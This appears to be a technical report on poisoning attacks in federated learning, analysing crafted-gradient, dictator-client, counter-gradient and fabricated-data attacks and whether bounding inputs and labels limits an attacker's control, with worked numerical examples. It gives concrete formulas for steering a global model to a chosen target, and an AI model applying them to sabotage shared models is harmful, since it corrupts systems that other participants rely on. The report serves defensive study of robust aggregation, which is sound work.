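# Bounded input domains as a defence against crafted-gradient poisoning in federated learning

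## Federated learning, crafted gradients and limits on inputs

Federated learning lets many participants train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each participant, or client, keeps its data on its own machine and sends a central server only a proposed change to the shared model, called the global model. The server combines the proposed changes into a new version and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the words they type make good training data, but people have reasons not to want them copied to a data centre.

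The server has to trust the updates that clients propose, because it never sees the data behind them. A malicious client can send a crafted gradient, which is an update chosen to push the global model towards the client's own goal. One proposed defence restricts the data from which a client may compute its update, for example to images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. It is not obvious whether this restriction prevents the attack or only makes it harder.

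### One round of training

A model of this kind is a list of numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how far the model's prediction for a data point is from the correct answer, called the label. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. To reduce the loss, training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, with the step size set by the learning rate, η.

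A round begins when the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current parameters w. Client k holds n_k data points, computes its average gradient g_k over them and sends it back. If K clients take part and hold n points between them, the server changes the parameters to

w − η · (n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ + … + n_K g_K) / n

so that a client with twice the data counts twice as much. That is the weighting of McMahan and colleagues. The textbook version in Jung (2026), in *Federated Learning*, is a plain average in which every selected client counts equally.

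Take a model with two parameters that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two features. Its loss is half the squared error, so the gradient at a data point is the error (prediction minus label) times the feature vector. The current parameters are (1, 1), η is 0.3, and three clients hold one data point each:

- Client A has features (1, 0) and label 3. The model predicts 1, so the error is −2 and the gradient is (−2, 0).
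- Client B has features (0, 1) and label 2. The model predicts 1, so the error is −1 and the gradient is (0, −1).
- Client C has features (1, 1) and label 5. The model predicts 2, so the error is −3 and the gradient is (−3, −3).

The three gradients average to about (−1.67, −1.33). The server subtracts 0.3 times this average and gets (1.5, 1.4). The parameters (3, 2) fit all three data points exactly, so the round has moved the model in the right direction.

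Communication is slow and costly for phones, so in McMahan and colleagues' Federated Averaging, each client can take several steps on its own copy of the model before returning its parameters to the server, which averages them. Two steps would move client A's parameters from (1, 1) to (1.6, 1) and then to (2.02, 1). With a single local step, the average is again (1.5, 1.4). With more steps, a client's update adds up gradients from several successive points, which matters for any argument based on limiting one gradient at a time.

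Now suppose that client C is malicious and wants the global model to have the parameters (−4, 0), its target model. The honest gradients of A and B sum to (−2, −1). With three equal clients and η at 0.3, the server subtracts a tenth of the sum of all three gradients. C needs that sum to be (50, 10), so it sends (52, 11). The server then computes (1, 1) − (5, 1) = (−4, 0), which gives C its target model after one round.

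### Gradient attacks and data poisoning

In a gradient attack, a malicious client sends any vector it likes as its update, as C does if it makes up (52, 11). Much of the literature calls such attacks or failures Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for machines that may behave arbitrarily. In data poisoning, the client fabricates data but computes the update from them correctly. C could have produced the same vector this way, using a data point with features (52, 11) and label 62. The model predicts 63 for that point, so the error is 1 and the gradient is (52, 11). The next section examines how far this trick generalises.

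Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that a client that invents its updates is easier to catch than one that poisons its data. Invented updates can be adapted to what the client observes during training, but they are more likely to look suspicious. A data poisoner can hand over its entire dataset and prove that it did every computation as instructed. In a field without clear right answers, such as content moderation, it can also insist that the data are its honest opinion. Nor does it need control over any software. On a recommendation platform, for example, it can poison the training data through what it views and likes.

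Analyses differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. An attacker that takes part as a client has the current parameters, since the server sends them to every participant. The attack that Farhadkhani and colleagues construct needs only the learning rates, the last two global models and the attacker's own target in addition. The attacker uses the change in the global model to estimate what the other clients sent. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) assume the attacker knows the parameters and the server's rules for combining and applying updates. Their attacker can't see the honest data used in the current step, but can use a separate sample from the same distribution.

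In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) assume a better-informed adversary. Their gradient attackers can collude and see everything that passes between the server and the honest clients. Their data poisoners know the distributions of the honest data but must fix their own datasets before training starts. Bouaziz and colleagues use the same term for a considerably stronger attacker, which can fabricate new data at every step.

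Boudou and colleagues proved that whether malicious clients poison their data or send crafted gradients can affect the trained model's accuracy on new data. They studied servers that replace the average with robust aggregation, which limits the influence of outlying updates. Their rule finds the group of updates with the smallest spread and averages only those. They measured stability, which is how much the loss can change when a single honest data point changes. With f malicious clients among n and a convex loss (one without false minima), data poisoning worsens stability by an amount proportional to f/(n − f), which stays below 1 as long as the attackers are a minority. Under gradient attacks, the corresponding term can grow like √(f/(n − 2f)) once malicious clients make up a third of the total, and this expression increases without bound as they approach half.

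Part of the gap arises because the poisoners commit to a fixed dataset. The rest comes from assuming that no data point, genuine or fabricated, can produce a gradient longer than some constant. For the squared error in the example above, this assumption holds only if the features, labels and parameters are all bounded. In this proof, the defender's advantage in facing data poisoning rather than a gradient attack therefore already depends on something like a limit on inputs.

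### What a limit can apply to

The input domain is the set of feature values the system's rules permit. It is bounded if all permitted values lie within a fixed distance of the origin.

Images are the easiest case. Bouaziz and colleagues use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers, which the encoding limits to whole numbers from 0 to 255. When these numbers are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, any picture is a vector of length at most √3,072, or about 55.

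A system can also limit the length of the feature vector directly. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) study a learner that receives examples one at a time and discards any whose feature vector is longer than a constant R. They note that R cannot be arbitrarily small in practice, because a tight limit also discards honest examples and slows learning.

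In tables of measurements, the limits often come from physics. One of the exercises in Jung uses hourly records from a Finnish weather station. Relative humidity runs from 0 to 100 per cent, wind direction from 0 to 360 degrees and the hour from 1 to 24. Rainfall cannot be negative but has no natural upper limit in the table, so the operator has to choose one, because a single column without an upper limit leaves the whole domain unbounded. Such records also allow finer rules, for instance that the minimum temperature of an hour may not exceed its maximum. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), reports a related effect in network security, though for attacks on models that are already trained. Methods that work on images produce infeasible inputs there because the features of real traffic depend on one another.

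All of these limits apply to features, and by themselves they do not stop client C. Suppose that both features must lie between 0 and 1 but the label can take any value. C reports the features (1, 0.2115) with a label of about −50.8. The model predicts about 1.2, so the error is 52 and the gradient is again (52, 11).

A limit on labels is therefore a separate matter. Classification has one built in, since each label must come from a fixed list of classes. In regression, the label is a number, so someone has to set a range. Some systems go further and don't let the attacker choose the label. Wang and colleagues call this a labelling oracle. The attacker supplies only the features, and a human annotator or an automatic method adds the label. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures determine their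 labels. Attacks under this restriction are called clean-label poisoning.

The server can also limit the updates rather than the data, and this requires no access to anyone's data. It can shorten any update vector above a certain length, or use a robust aggregation rule such as Multi-Krum, which recurs in the experiments. Multi-Krum scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbours and averages the updates with the best scores.

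The table shows how the different limits affect the example. In each attack, client C sends whatever brings the global model closest to (−4, 0) in one round, while clients A and B stay honest.

| Rule in force | What C sends | Global model after the round |
|---|---|---|
| None, and C is honest | (−3, −3) | (1.5, 1.4) |
| None | (52, 11) | (−4, 0) |
| Features from 0 to 1, any label | (52, 11) | (−4, 0) |
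| Features from 0 to 1, labels from 0 to 5 | (2, 2) | (1.0, 0.9) |
| Update no longer than 5 | (4.89, 1.03) | (0.71, 1.00) |

With both features and labels limited, the worst C can do is report the features (1, 1) with the label 0. The permitted gradients are the vectors that permitted data can produce at the current parameters, and in this example none has an entry above 2. The limit on length lets C send a longer vector in exactly the direction it wants, but that limit still holds for a client that ignores its data altogether.

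### Control, damage and cost

The table covers a single round, but C can take part in later rounds too, and a small push in each may add up to a large one. C also has to keep the model at its target after reaching it. At (−4, 0), the honest gradients of A and B are (−7, 0) and (0, −2), which pull the model back, so C has to send (7, 2) every round to hold it there. A target model is reachable if training can converge to it, given the honest data and a stated share of poisoned data. An attacker has full control if it can bring the global model to any target model it chooses.

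Damage is the loss of accuracy that an attacker causes, regardless of the model's resulting parameters. NIST distinguishes availability poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs, from targeted poisoning, which changes its predictions for a few chosen inputs.

An attacker with full control of a model can also ruin it. Farhadkhani and colleagues gave their attacker a target model with zero accuracy, which reads every handwritten 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on, up to 9, which it reads as 0. A model needs quite particular parameters to be wrong that consistently. The attacker in Bouaziz and colleagues' work only wants a ten-class classifier to do no better than guessing, at about 10 per cent accuracy, and any useless setting of the parameters will achieve that. A bound on inputs might therefore put most target models out of reach and still leave an attacker able to ruin the model.

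The remaining question is how many clients it takes to achieve a goal that one client cannot achieve under the bound. The poisoned share must be defined carefully, because it may refer to clients or to data points. Suppose that client C held eight data points, and clients A and B held one each. C would be a third of the clients but would hold 80 per cent of the data points. Its update would count for 80 per cent under McMahan and colleagues' weighting by data points, but for a third under a plain average.

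These three questions all presuppose that clients obey the bound. In Wang and colleagues' work, the learner reads every example and can discard any outside the limit. In Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments, the attacker restricts itself to inputs within the limit. A federated server receives updates without the data, so it cannot check whether clients obey the bound. Until the section on enforcement, this report nevertheless assumes that they do.

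## How one client can control the model when inputs are unbounded

Client C reached its target by cancelling the other clients' gradients and adding a push of its own. This works whenever the server combines updates by a weighted sum, however many clients take part. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved it for a server that multiplies each client's vector Vᵢ by a fixed non-zero weight aᵢ and adds up the results:

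F = a₁V₁ + a₂V₂ + … + aₙVₙ

In a plain average, every weight is 1/n. Suppose that client n wants the server to arrive at some vector U. It sends

Vₙ = (U − a₁V₁ − … − aₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / aₙ

The honest terms cancel, and F equals U. This is how C arrived at (52, 11).

If the server lowers C's weight, C can compensate by sending a longer vector. A weight of zero would stop C, but as Blanchard and colleagues point out, the server would first have to know which client is malicious.

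The formula for Vₙ contains all the honest vectors. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the attacker sees them before sending its own, which an ordinary client can't do.

### Hitting the target without seeing the other updates

Farhadkhani and colleagues found a way around this. They study personalised federated learning, in which each client n keeps a local model θₙ alongside the global model w. An autocomplete system might use the local model to learn one person's writing habits. Training minimises the sum, over all clients, of

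Lₙ(θₙ) + λ‖w − θₙ‖²

The first term measures how badly the local model fits the client's own data. The second penalises the squared distance between the local and global models, weighted by λ. As λ grows, the local models merge with the global one and the system becomes ordinary federated learning.

In each round, a client receives w, refits its local model and sends back the gradient of the penalty, 2λ(w − θₙ). The server adds up these vectors and subtracts η times the sum. A local model could have any parameters, so any vector could be an honest update and the server can't reject one as impossible. (It could if the penalty used the unsquared distance, which limits the length of honest updates.)

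Their counter-gradient attack works out after each round what the honest clients must have sent. Call the honest clients' combined gradient in round t hₜ, and the attacker's own vector mₜ. The last update was wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − η(hₜ₋₁ + mₜ₋₁), and the attacker knows everything in this equation except hₜ₋₁. It solves for hₜ₋₁, guesses that hₜ will be about the same, and sends

mₜ = (wₜ − w\*)/η − hₜ₋₁

where w\* is the target model. The new global model is then

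wₜ₊₁ = w\* − η(hₜ − hₜ₋₁)

so the attacker misses its target by η times the change in the honest gradient since the previous round. As the model settles, the honest gradient stops changing and the miss shrinks to nothing.

Client C can use the same method under plain averaging. The server in the example subtracts a tenth of the sum of the gradients, so 0.1 replaces η. In the first round, C has no information about the honest gradients, so it guesses that they sum to zero.

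| Round | What C sends | Global model after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (50, 10) | (−3.80, 0.10) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (−3.52, 0.09) |
| 3 | (11.6, 2.8) | (−4.03, 0.00) |
| 4 | (6.24, 1.92) | (−3.95, 0.01) |
| 5 | (7.54, 2.09) | (−4.01, 0.00) |

The model closes in on the target (−4, 0), and C's vector closes in on the (7, 2) that holds it there.

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that against the squared penalty, the attack always brings the global model exactly to the target. The proof requires convex, smooth losses and honest clients that fully refit their local models in every round. The learning rate must be constant and at most 1/(3L), where L bounds how fast the honest clients' combined gradient can change as the global model moves. Under these conditions the model's movements shrink by at least a constant factor each round, so the model must converge, and the equation above implies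 that it can only converge to the target.

They also tried the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Ten honest clients held 6,000 images each, and a single attacker tried to make the global model read every digit as the next one up. The attacker got its target model by training on relabelled images. The conditions of the proof did not hold, because the clients took only one gradient step per round on their local models and the learning rate fell over time. The distance between the global model and the target still fell to zero.

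### Erasing other clients or choosing an accuracy

Two papers from 2025 put crafted updates to other uses. Alipour and Amiri (2025), in *Power to the Clients*, describe what they call a dictator client, which wants the global model to turn out as if it alone had taken part. It keeps a private copy v of the model and trains it only on its own data. In each round it sends

(its own gradient at vₜ) + (wₜ − vₜ)/η

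The second part moves the global model back onto the private copy, and the first part then takes the next training step. The client must know the server's learning rate, which it can estimate after one round. It needs no information about the other clients' data or updates, but the analysis assumes every client takes part in every round.

The dictator removes what the other clients contributed in earlier rounds but doesn't predict what they will send in the current one. The global model therefore always differs from the private copy by η times the honest clients' latest gradients. Alipour and Amiri consider this difference negligible. The counter-gradient attack has a smaller error because its error depends only on how much those gradients change between rounds.

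In the experiments, five clients trained a small neural network on MNIST, and each client held only two of the ten digits. Ordinary training gave 96 per cent accuracy on the first client's digits and between 66 and 88 per cent on the others'. When the first client acted as dictator, accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent on its own digits and fell to zero on all the rest. Complete erasure should produce zero, because a model trained only on 0s and 1s will never output 7. Results on CIFAR-10 images followed the same pattern. Only one client can act as dictator. If all of them try, their corrections add up and the loss grows instead of falling.

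*Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that is meant to go unnoticed. A company might want to make a competitor's model slightly worse, for instance, without anyone suspecting sabotage. The attacker first obtains a reference model with the accuracy it wants, for example by stopping training early. It then applies sliding mode control, an engineering technique for keeping a system on a set course despite disturbances. Its clients send altered local models that shrink the gap between the global model and the reference model exponentially. One setting determines how fast the gap shrinks, and another lets the attacker change the end point midway.

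Pan and colleagues tested the attack on neural networks under nine aggregation rules, most of them designed to resist malicious clients. By default, their attacker controlled five of 50 clients, so the results don't show what a single client could do. With plain averaging, the CIFAR-10 model reached 66.6 per cent accuracy without an attack. Attackers who aimed for 60, 55 and 50 per cent got 59.8, 56.4 and 50.9. The attack was less precise when the server took the median of each parameter. On MNIST, an attacker who aimed for 80 per cent under that rule got 69.7.

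Pan and colleagues proved that the global model's parameters converge to the chosen end point, so the accuracy depends on choosing a suitable one. Their control formula includes a term for how the honest clients' models are changing. The attacker they describe receives only the global model, so it would have to estimate that term.

### From crafted gradients to fabricated data

All of these attackers send made-up updates, which the server could prevent if it could force every client to compute its updates correctly from a dataset. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, forcing clients to do this would not protect the final model.

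The theorem holds for any target model, with the honest clients' data fixed. If a converging gradient attack can bring the global model to the target, then the attacker can also use fabricated data to bring the model as close to the target as they like. The converse is also true.

The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and a property called local PAC\* learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the asterisk indicates that the definition ignores how much computation is needed. The property holds if a client that supplies enough honest data can be almost certain of getting a local model very close to the one it wants, whatever data the others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved it for linear regression and for logistic regression, a standard method of classification. It is a reasonable guarantee to offer honest clients, since it gives them a reason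 to take part. But an attacker gets the same guarantee, because the system can't distinguish sincere preferences from false ones.

The proof uses an intermediate step, called a model attack, between the gradient attack and the fabricated data. In this attack, the client fixes its local model at parameters of its choice and computes all its updates correctly from them.

To turn a gradient attack into a model attack, the attacker takes the vector m that its updates approach as training settles. It then needs a local model θ for which an honest client would send m once the global model is at the target w\*. That client would send 2λ(w\* − θ), so the attacker sets θ = w\* − m/(2λ).

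This local model can be far from any model an honest client would train. When training has settled, the penalty gradients sum to zero, so the global model is the average of all the local models. Suppose each model has a single parameter, and ten honest clients have so much data that their local models stay at 2. An attacker who wants the global model to be −1 needs a local model of −31, because (10 × 2 − 31) / 11 = −1. Against 100 honest clients, it would need −301.

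Finally, the attacker fabricates data that lead to this local model by labelling a large number of inputs as that model would. By local PAC\* learning, the attacker's trained local model is then close to the intended one, and the global model is close to the target.

A fixed dataset can reproduce only the end state of a gradient attack, which is why the theorem requires the attack to converge. The model may not reach that state at the same speed or by the same path. The theorem also doesn't cover whole neural networks. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters but not its predictions, so a client's data can't determine a single set of parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that the theory does apply to the last layer of a network if all the other layers are fixed.

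The theorem sets no limit on how much data the attacker may need. In the MNIST experiment, the attacker might have needed to label a very large number of random images, so Farhadkhani and colleagues looked for more informative ones. They moved each random image to a nearby point where the attacker's local model gave all ten digits the same probability, then added a little noise. Labels for these images show exactly where the model's boundaries between digits lie. With 2,000 such images against the honest clients' 60,000, the attacker made the global model relabel the digits as it wanted.

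Two features of this experiment made the attack easier. Training converged slowly, so Farhadkhani and colleagues started it close to where they expected it to end. The result therefore confirms that training converges to the poisoned model, but not that it would get there quickly from an ordinary start. The fabricated images could also contain pixel values outside the range 0 to 1, which no real MNIST image does.

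### A single data point

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that in linear regression with the squared penalty, for any honest data and any target model, a client can submit a single data point that makes training produce exactly the target model.

The attacker computes h, the sum of the honest clients' gradients when the global model is at the target. Its own vector must be −h to cancel this sum, so it needs the local model θ = w\* + h/(2λ), as before. To get it, the attacker submits a data point with features h and a label 1 more than θ predicts. (The paper has 1 less, but the gradients cancel only with 1 more.) The error is then −1, so the gradient at this point is −h, which balances the penalty pulling the local model towards the global one.

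In the example with ten honest clients and λ = 1, the honest gradients at the target sum to −60. The attacker submits the feature −60. Its local model of −31 predicts 1,860 for that feature, so it sets the label one higher, at 1,861. Against 100 honest clients, the feature would be −600 and the label 180,601.

The feature vector grows in proportion to N, the number of clients, because it is a sum over the honest clients. The label grows as N² because it is the product of the feature vector and a local model that also grows with N. Without local models, the label grows only as N. In that case, client C could use the features (−7, −2) with the label 29. At C's target (−4, 0), the model predicts 28, so the gradient is (7, 2), as required. With 100 copies each of clients A and B, C would need the features (−700, −200) and the label 2,801.

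C can choose one data point before training and compute every update from it correctly, whereas in the first section it had to invent a new point to suit the current parameters. The learning rate must be low enough, because long feature vectors make training overshoot. At the example's rate of 0.3, the point (−7, −2) would keep the model from converging. C can avoid this by dividing the features by ten and making the error ten times larger. The features (−0.7, −0.2) with the label 12.8 have the same gradient at the target, and training converges there.

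Such sizes are a weakness of the attack because, as Farhadkhani and colleagues note, with many clients the features would lie so far outside the normal range that basic outlier detection could flag them. A bounded input domain would rule out such points from the start, provided that labels are bounded too. Together, these bounds limit the gradient that any single data point can produce at a given target model. The honest clients' combined pull away from that target grows as more of them join, so in a large enough system one permitted data point could no longer balance it. However, Farhadkhani and colleagues add that an attacker could replace the one extreme point with a number of ordinary-sized points that grows as N².

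## Which gradients a bounded input domain permits

In the examples so far, each data point produced a gradient equal to its feature vector times the model's error. Gradients in the standard classification models have the same form, so a limit on the features also limits the gradients.

### The input times an error

Least-squares regression, the model in those examples, predicts w·x, the sum of each feature times its parameter. Raising one parameter slightly changes the prediction in proportion to the matching feature, and the loss by the error times that change. For a label y, the gradient is therefore

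(w·x − y)x

Logistic regression chooses between two classes, 0 and 1. It turns the score s = w·x into a probability for class 1, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class. For label 1 this is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which has slope p − 1 in s. For label 0 it is log(1 + eˢ), which has slope p. Both cases give the gradient

(p − y)x

Softmax regression handles any number of classes. Each class k has its own parameter vector wₖ and score wₖ·x, and its probability pₖ is e to the power of that score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. With the same loss, the gradient for wₖ is

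(pₖ − yₖ)x

where yₖ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If the model gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the label is the third class, the errors are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, prove that these errors always sum to zero. Training therefore never changes the sum of the class vectors, whatever the data. This costs an attacker nothing, because adding the same vector to every wₖ leaves the predictions unchanged.

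### How long a permitted gradient can be

Suppose no permitted feature vector is longer than R. In logistic regression, p − y lies between −1 and 1, so no gradient is longer than R. In softmax regression, the vector of errors is longest when the model puts all its probability on a wrong class. Its entries are then 1, −1 and zeros, so its length is √2 and no gradient is longer than √2·R. Both limits hold for all parameter values.

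In least squares with feature vectors of length at most R, the prediction can be as large as |w|R, where |w| is the length of the parameter vector. If labels lie between −Y and Y, the error is at most |w|R + Y and the gradient's length is at most (|w|R + Y)R. A client reaches this limit by using the label −Y and a feature vector of length R in the direction of w.

If labels are unconstrained, a client can produce any gradient g by choosing features x of length R in the direction of g and the label w·x − |g|/R. Client C, for example, reported a label of about −50.8.

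| Model | Longest gradient for R = 1 | Longest gradient for R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, any label | no limit | no limit |
| Least squares, labels from −1 to 1, \|w\| = 1 | 2 | 110 |
| Least squares, labels from −1 to 1, \|w\| = 10 | 11 | 1,010 |
| Logistic regression | 1 | 10 |
| Softmax regression | 1.41 | 14.1 |

Most models also have an intercept, a parameter that shifts the prediction by a constant. It acts like the weight on an extra feature fixed at 1, so R becomes √(R² + 1) in these formulas.

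For colour pictures with pixels from 0 to 1, R is about 55. A mid-grey picture has length 28, so an attacker who uses the brightest permitted picture only doubles the length. The error has a larger effect on the gradient. If a logistic model gives an honest data point's correct class a probability of 0.99, the error has size 0.01. The same point with the wrong label has an error of 0.99 and a gradient 99 times as long. Bounding the features does not reduce this ratio, which grows as the model improves.

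Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026), in *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*, bound features to protect privacy. In one experiment, four clients train a classifier for pump faults, and each adds random noise to its updates to hide the contribution of any single record. The amount of noise depends on how much one record can change an update. Hernandez et al. therefore rescale every feature to lie between 0 and 1, then scale each record to a length of at most 1. Their loss function differs from the softmax loss but also limits each record's gradient to √2·R.

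### Which way it can point

Pixel values are never negative, so in least squares and logistic regression, every nonzero entry of a single image's gradient has the same sign as the error. With two features, this excludes half of all directions. With ten, it leaves two of the 1,024 possible sign combinations.

In *Lecture 6*, Farhadi and Pratt (2024) use the same fact to explain why some neural networks train slowly. If some parameters need to rise and others to fall, training has to zigzag towards the solution. They add that using several data points at once helps.

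A feature that is zero in every permitted input restricts gradients more severely. Its entry in the gradient is the error times zero, so its parameter never changes, however many points a client combines. The client therefore cannot reach a target model with a different value for that parameter. Likewise, if two features are equal in every permitted input, their entries in every gradient are equal.

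If pixels may take any value between 0 and 1, an attacker can submit pictures of handwritten digits with white corners, although honest ones nearly always have black (0) corners. When the honest corners are black, the honest clients' gradients in a linear model are zero for the corner parameters, so they do nothing to counter the attacker there.

Logistic regression excludes some gradients even when features are unbounded. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) shows that w·g, the product of the parameters and the gradient, never falls below about −0.28. Since the server subtracts the gradient, a very negative value would lengthen w and make the model more confident. But w·g is negative only for points the model already classifies correctly, and for high scores their error shrinks faster than the score grows. Bounded features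 also impose an upper limit of |w|R on w·g.

### Averages over several data points

A client with several data points sends the average of their gradients. By repeating some points more often than others, it can come as close as it likes to any weighted average of permitted gradients. The set of these weighted averages is the convex hull of the permitted gradients. For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Lu and colleagues use it to describe what any poisoned dataset can contribute.

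In logistic regression with two features between 0 and 1 and both parameters at zero, the model gives every input a probability of ½, so the error is ½ or −½. A single example's gradient can lie anywhere in two squares, one with both entries between 0 and ½ and the other with both between −½ and 0. The convex hull of these squares is a hexagon that also contains gradients with mixed signs, such as (¼, −¼). A client gets (¼, −¼) by averaging (½, 0), which comes from features (1, 0) with label 0, and (0, −½), which comes from features (0, 1) with label 1.

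No permitted average is longer in that direction. The longest gradient in the direction (1, 1) is (½, ½), which is twice as long. Averaging therefore gives an attacker more directions, but the gradients are shorter in directions that need points with opposite errors. Averaged gradients also stay within the length limits in the table, because an average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them.

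An attacker who needs one exact gradient from one data point may have no choice of point. In softmax regression with intercepts, the gradient for a class's intercept is the error, and dividing the rest of that class's gradient by it gives the features. The gradient thus determines the data point. If that point lies outside the input domain, no other single point can replace it. Suliman and colleagues extend this result to fully connected neural networks. (An exception is an input that leaves every neuron in the first layer inactive, since the first layer's gradient is then zero.)

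Many different batches of data can produce the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues studied whether a company could falsely claim to have trained its model on other data. For a small network with eight hidden neurons, they altered a batch of 32 handwritten digits while keeping the gradient the same to within about 10⁻⁷. Their method amounts to solving a system of linear equations, which can have infinitely many solutions, but it doesn't keep pixels within the valid range. They conjecture that finding an exact match with valid pixels and labels may be computationally infeasible. This conjecture doesn't apply to an attacker who only needs to approximate a gradient.

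### Several local steps

When a client takes several local steps, it computes each gradient at different parameters, so its total update may lie outside the convex hull for the global model it received. In logistic regression, the limits on each step add up. For example, at a learning rate of 0.3 and R = 1, five steps can move the parameters by at most 1.5. Federated Averaging has each client make a fixed number of passes over its data, so a client with more data takes more steps and can move the parameters further.

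In least squares, the steps can compound because a longer parameter vector permits longer gradients. Suppose a model has one parameter, currently 1, and a client holds a data point with feature 10 and label 0. The error is 10 and the gradient 100, so at a learning rate of 0.3 the first step takes the parameter to −29. Each further step multiplies it by −29, so after five steps it is below −20 million. The client has computed every gradient correctly from a permitted point with an ordinary label.

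Honest clients whose features stay near 1 would notice no problem at this learning rate. To prevent such growth, the operator must keep the learning rate times R² at or below 2, which here limits R to about 2.6. A bound far above the length of typical data may therefore offer little protection when clients take local steps.

### Neural networks

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input by parameters called weights and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. Bouaziz and colleagues describe three nested sets of vectors. The largest contains every vector with one entry per parameter, and a gradient attack can use any of them. The middle set contains the gradients that data can produce if features may take any value. The smallest contains only the gradients that permitted inputs and labels can produce.

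The main network in Bouaziz and colleagues' work has 1.6 million parameters, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values for an attacker to choose. For a given label, the gradients of single images therefore form a surface of at most 3,072 dimensions in a space of 1.6 million, and almost every vector lies off that surface. Removing the bounds on pixel values extends the surface but adds no dimensions, so for a single image most of the restriction comes from having to compute the gradient from data.

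Combining pictures gives an attacker more values to choose. With 521 pictures, there are about as many free values as the network has parameters, but this doesn't guarantee that the average gradient can match every vector. Bouaziz and colleagues note that the set of possible gradients is hard to describe, so an attacker can't tell in advance whether a given vector belongs to it. They search numerically for pictures whose gradients come close to serving the attacker's aim, moving any invalid pixel value back into range after each step.

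The last layer of a classifier is a softmax regression on the outputs of the layers before it. Lu and colleagues show that its gradient is those outputs times the errors. The gradient's length is therefore at most √2 times the length of the outputs. Limiting the pixels alone does not limit the outputs, because they also depend on the weights.

Even when inputs are bounded, gradients can grow with the network's weights. Suppose a network with two weights, u and v, computes the score v·u·x from a single feature x between 0 and 1 and applies logistic regression to the result. The gradient for u is (p − y)·v·x, where p is the predicted probability and y is the label. If v is 1,000, a permitted input can produce a gradient of almost 1,000, and this limit grows with v.

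Barczewski and Ramon (2023), in *DP-SGD with weight clipping*, derive a general limit on the length of a layer's gradient. The limit is the product of the steepest slope of the loss, the length of the layer's input, and the factors by which the later layers can lengthen a vector. The layer's input can be as long as R times the factors of the earlier layers. In a five-layer network without intercepts, where the steepest slope of the loss is √2 and each layer can double the length of a vector, the limit for each layer is √2 × 2⁴ × R, or about 23R. If each layer can triple the length, the limit is about 115R.

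This is a worst case, and gradients in practice may stay well below it. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten clients, one of which had false labels. The distance between its gradient and the honest average stayed bounded throughout training. When each honest client held pictures of only one class, honest gradients lay about as far from their average as the poisoned one did. But this attacker changed only labels and did not try to increase the model's weights. An attacker that increased them in early rounds could produce larger gradients later from the same permitted inputs.

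A fixed limit on gradients also requires a cap on the weights. In *DP-SGD Without Clipping*, Béthune, Masséna and colleagues (2023) require bounded inputs, a loss with limited slope, and layers that can't lengthen a vector by more than a set factor. They enforce the last condition by adjusting the weights after every training step. If the factor is above 1, the limit on gradients grows exponentially with the number of layers. If it is below 1, the signal fades in a deep network, which then hardly learns. If it is exactly 1 and the layers have no intercepts, the limit grows only with the square root of the number of layers. The method was developed for privacy, but a federated server could apply the same cap to the global model, since it holds the weights and doesn't need access to the data.

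## Whether a bounded domain removes control or weakens it

An attacker restricted to a bounded input domain can still use more inputs. Whether this helps depends on the gradients at the target model, because training can converge there only if the gradients of all the data, honest and fabricated, sum to zero.

### When a target model is reachable

Lu and colleagues use this condition as their definition. Let H be the average gradient of the honest data at the target model, and P the average gradient of the poisoned data there. Suppose that poisoned points make up a share α of all data points. The target is reachable at that share if the attacker can find permitted data for which

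(1 − α)H + αP = 0

Their first theorem puts the same condition geometrically. Solving the equation for P gives

P = −H(1 − α)/α

so P must point in exactly the opposite direction to H. It must be nine times as long as H if the poisoned share is 10 per cent, equally long at 50 per cent, and a ninth as long at 90 per cent. The averages a poisoner can produce make up the convex hull of the permitted gradients. The target is therefore reachable at share α if and only if the hull contains this vector.

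If the honest data obey the same limits as the poisoned data, the average gradient of the combined dataset also lies in the hull. This average can't be zero when zero lies outside the hull, so no number of poisoned points will make the target reachable.

Lu and colleagues draw only this negative conclusion, but a positive one follows from the same equation. If zero lies strictly inside the hull, with some room in every direction, then the required P also lies inside the hull at some share α below 100 per cent, because P shrinks towards zero as α approaches 1.

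| Position of zero at the target | Poisoned share of data points that is enough |
|---|---|
| The hull contains every vector | Any share |
| Zero lies strictly inside a limited hull | A large enough share |
| Zero lies on the edge of the hull | Depends on the direction of H |
| Zero lies outside the hull | None |

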